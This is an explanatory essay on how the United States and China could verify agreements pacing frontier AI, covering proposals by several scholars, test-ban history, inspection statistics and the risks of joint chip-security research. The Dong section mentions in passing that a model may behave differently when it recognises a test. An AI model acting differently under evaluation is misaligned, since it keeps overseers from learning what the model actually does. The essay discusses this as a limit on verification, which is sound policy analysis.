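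Some people who build AI in the United States want the government to prepare for limits. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces the next ones. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that verification would let the United States and China slow development without naive trust.

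Policy researchers have received the letter cautiously. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, agrees that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds other parts of the case less convincing. The Center for American Progress was more sympathetic. It wanted Trump and Xi to use their September meeting to gain time for work on controlling AI, and then to issue a joint statement, but the two leaders issued separate statements.

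### The Chinese position

Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, and in Shenzhen he asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These statements set a goal but don't cover what access China would give foreign inspectors. China's internet regulator raised more specific concerns in the H20 dispute, when it objected to location tracking and remote shutdown, both of which a treaty might use.

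Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more strongly for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating, and argues that the Cold War powers cooperated without waiting for trust because they had seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. For AI, Dong wants tests of dangerous capabilities before release and tamper-evident records of what each model did. Cryptographic proofs would let outsiders check both without seeing the weights or data.

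Dong objects mainly to American institutions deciding which models count as dangerous, mostly using tests designed for American products, because Beijing then can't separate the verdict from the interests of American companies. Dong says terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that help to justify measures such as export controls. Dong also says that an open Chinese promise of safety, however sincere, gives Washington little reassurance without outside verification.

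This complaint applies more to some rules than to others. A test for help with biological weapons depends on someone's choice of questions and pass mark, whereas both countries would get the same count of arithmetic operations once they agreed on how to count. China might therefore find a compute limit easier to check on equal terms, but it could still object to where the limit is set. A cap might keep the trailing country permanently behind, while the leading country would give up more by stopping.

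Dong doesn't speak for the Chinese government. Dong also writes that verification is limited because developers update models quickly, nobody fully understands their inner workings, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong therefore wants both countries to design checks together and carry them out continuously. According to another article from CISS at Tsinghua University, where Dong works, the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important. That agreement is useful, but they would still have to settle who may inspect whose data centres.

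### Three approaches in one paper

On 24 November 2026, days after the Shenzhen summit, a group of Chinese, American and European scholars published a paper through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, ask how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

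- **Oversight-based** verification
- **Proof-based** verification
- **Infrastructure-based** verification

Existing techniques fit these labels fairly well. Inspections and outside testing are forms of oversight, and zero-knowledge proofs of inference or training are the obvious candidates for proof. Chips that sign reports, network taps and sealed checking facilities are infrastructure. Each approach needs the others. A mathematical proof can't show that a data centre did no other work, people must check that nobody has bypassed a network tap, and an inspector can't see a calculation inside a chip.

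One checkable version of the September promise to report incidents might require each state to report, within 24 hours, any case in which an AI system broke into a computer network without permission. A joint commission could review the reports and ask questions. Checking would rely on tamper-evident logs of what AI agents did, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that a log contained no such break-in without revealing the log. Defining a reportable incident would still be difficult, because a state that uses AI for espionage would not want to report a successful operation.

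Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They don't claim that the governments are ready to sign anything. They present the work as preparation for more capable systems, which may require more ambitious measures. The paper is good evidence that scholars from rival countries can describe the problem in the same terms, but much weaker evidence that those countries' intelligence services would accept the same solution.

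### Three inspections or seven

Harack and colleagues make the strongest case that states could verify an AI agreement if they wanted one. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they find that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances. In one scheme, narrow-purpose equipment in each data centre would commit the prover to its records, and a jointly verified data centre would check those records in private. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which face both political and technical barriers.

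Ben Harack, the lead author, thinks computers could succeed where human inspectors caused alarm. In *AI Verification* (2026), he points out that an inspector remembers everything he sees, while the two sides can examine a program line by line to make sure it keeps and sends only the agreed result. He considers today's confidential computing good enough for commercial models. For state secrets, he thinks it might be foolhardy to assume that the United States or China couldn't break it, so he wants the jointly guarded data centre.

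Sceptics doubt that better instruments would produce an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have needed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that no technical expert had derived either one.

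A calculation with invented figures shows why science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, 10 of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. Seven is better, but whether either number makes a ban verifiable depends on how much a government would gain from cheating, how much it fears exposure, and how many visits by foreign inspectors its generals will tolerate.

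An AI treaty would raise the same kind of question about records instead of tremors. If 3,200 random checks would catch a forbidden run 87 per cent of the time, two states could agree on that calculation and still disagree about whether a 13 per cent chance of missing the run is acceptable. They would also have to settle how many racks an inspector may open and how often a failed check may lead to a visit.

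Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. For example, better software for finding hidden training runs in a data centre's power readings may also reveal more about how efficiently the inspected state trains its models. If so, that state demands less detailed readings, which leave more room for cheating. Opponents of the treaty in the verifier's own parliament then point to that gap and ask for more access.

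Supporters have a good reply to part of this objection. In 1963 more assurance meant more foreigners on Soviet soil, whereas a sealed computer can check more records without revealing more about each one. The reply is weaker for things a verifier has to measure from outside, such as how busy a site is. It also works only if both governments want a deal. The Trilateral Initiative lapsed even though its experts had reported no technical obstacle to verification.

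Coe and Vaynman's model shows where the two arguments differ. A better instrument may make a deal possible, but only if the deal creates a surplus, S, that a cheater would lose. If S is zero, no instrument will deter a state that expects to profit from cheating.

The surplus, S, could well be small for AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. If a large lead in AI gave one country a lasting and decisive advantage, that country would have little reason to accept monitoring that weakened its lead. Bessent's remarks about preserving the American lead fit this pattern. Harack answers that each side may need credible evidence that the other is not building a system that would give it such an advantage, because otherwise the fear of a decisive lead could itself cause a war. That would make the surplus very large, but only for governments that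 took the danger seriously.

The test-ban talks support both arguments. The 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Verification methods helped determine what two willing governments could sign, although they had not created the wish for an agreement.

Daley suggests that the United States and China might accept a weaker agreement before a cap. Each would declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. A jointly governed office would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for limited access if something looked wrong. This agreement would make surprises less damaging, and it is closer to the incident channel than a cap would be. It would not be much easier to verify than a cap, because the office would still have to find undeclared runs. But a missed violation would do less harm, because the other state would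 lose some warning time while continuing its own development.

### What they could study first

Harack and colleagues argue that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security. Baker and colleagues agree that the technologies need significant work, since many still have to be built or tested against attacks. Neither government would have to accept a limit to begin this work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, suggests sharing information about some emerging threats and testing methods through the official dialogue. Track II talks, unofficial meetings of scholars and other experts, could cover less sensitive subjects.

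Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere treat verification as a shared scientific problem. They could decide which capabilities to test and what evidence a developer should provide. Bucknall and colleagues also consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals, but working together on some parts of it would reveal far more than working on others.

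| Joint project | Use in a later treaty | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for counting operations | Both sides calculate the same total | Very little |
| Optical splitters and network taps | Both sides have tested the parts | Little, if the equipment is built only for verification |
| Reproducible arithmetic | Re-run work gives an exact match | Some software skills that also help with training |
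| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Agreed questions and pass marks | Weapons knowledge, and which threats worry the other side |
| Attacks on chip security | Flaws come to light before a treaty depends on the chips | How to break chips that guard the other side's models |

The early rows are sensible places to start. A joint team could spend a year deciding how to count recomputed operations, or building a tap from simple parts, without using a secret model. Nuclear laboratories similarly tested their instruments on cobalt-60 or unclassified plutonium. The AI equivalent would be a small public model running on old chips, in a building that neither side uses for anything else.

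### When the rival learns too much

Research on chip security is more dangerous because attack and defence use the same knowledge. If a Chinese engineer finds a way to extract the signing key from an H100, China can report it and help repair the system, or keep it secret and use the method against American companies that protect their models with the same feature. The United States would have the same choice if an American engineer found a flaw in a Huawei chip. Even an honest report helps the rival if the flaw is in circuits that nobody can repair.

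A simple statistical method can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose an American team and a Chinese team attack the same device separately and each finds ten flaws, five of them the same. The American team has found half of the flaws on the Chinese list, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 15, so about five remain.

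The estimate fails if one team sees the other's list first. The Chinese team could then report only the five flaws that the Americans had already found, and the estimated total would fall to ten, as if the Americans had found everything. Each team should therefore hand over a hash of its list before either list is opened. If a team then hid a random half of the flaws it had found, it would still report about two or three of the shared ones, and the estimate would stay near 20. But a clever team would report the obvious flaws and hide the obscure ones, so the method can give warning of unreported flaws but can't prove that a device is safe.

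The two countries could avoid much of this danger by testing the equipment for flaws separately and cooperating only on parts made for verification. A flaw in a special-purpose tap does not give a spy a way into a commercial data centre. This is another reason to prefer simple devices to the security features of ordinary AI chips, besides the question of whose keys the chips contain.

Joint work on detection has a similar problem, because a team that learns how to recognise training in power readings also learns how to disguise it. The two sides can publish the general method and keep the exact alarm settings private, but a prover will want to know those settings before it accepts an accusation. One advantage of publishing everything is that nobody relies on a detection method that works only while it stays secret.

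Export controls could obstruct even harmless projects. A shared testbed in a third country would probably use American chips, and Chinese researchers might need to operate them remotely. The United States has just tightened its rules on such remote access, so the project could need special permission from the US government, which would also have to approve the talks. Trump and Xi could arrange that permission at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.
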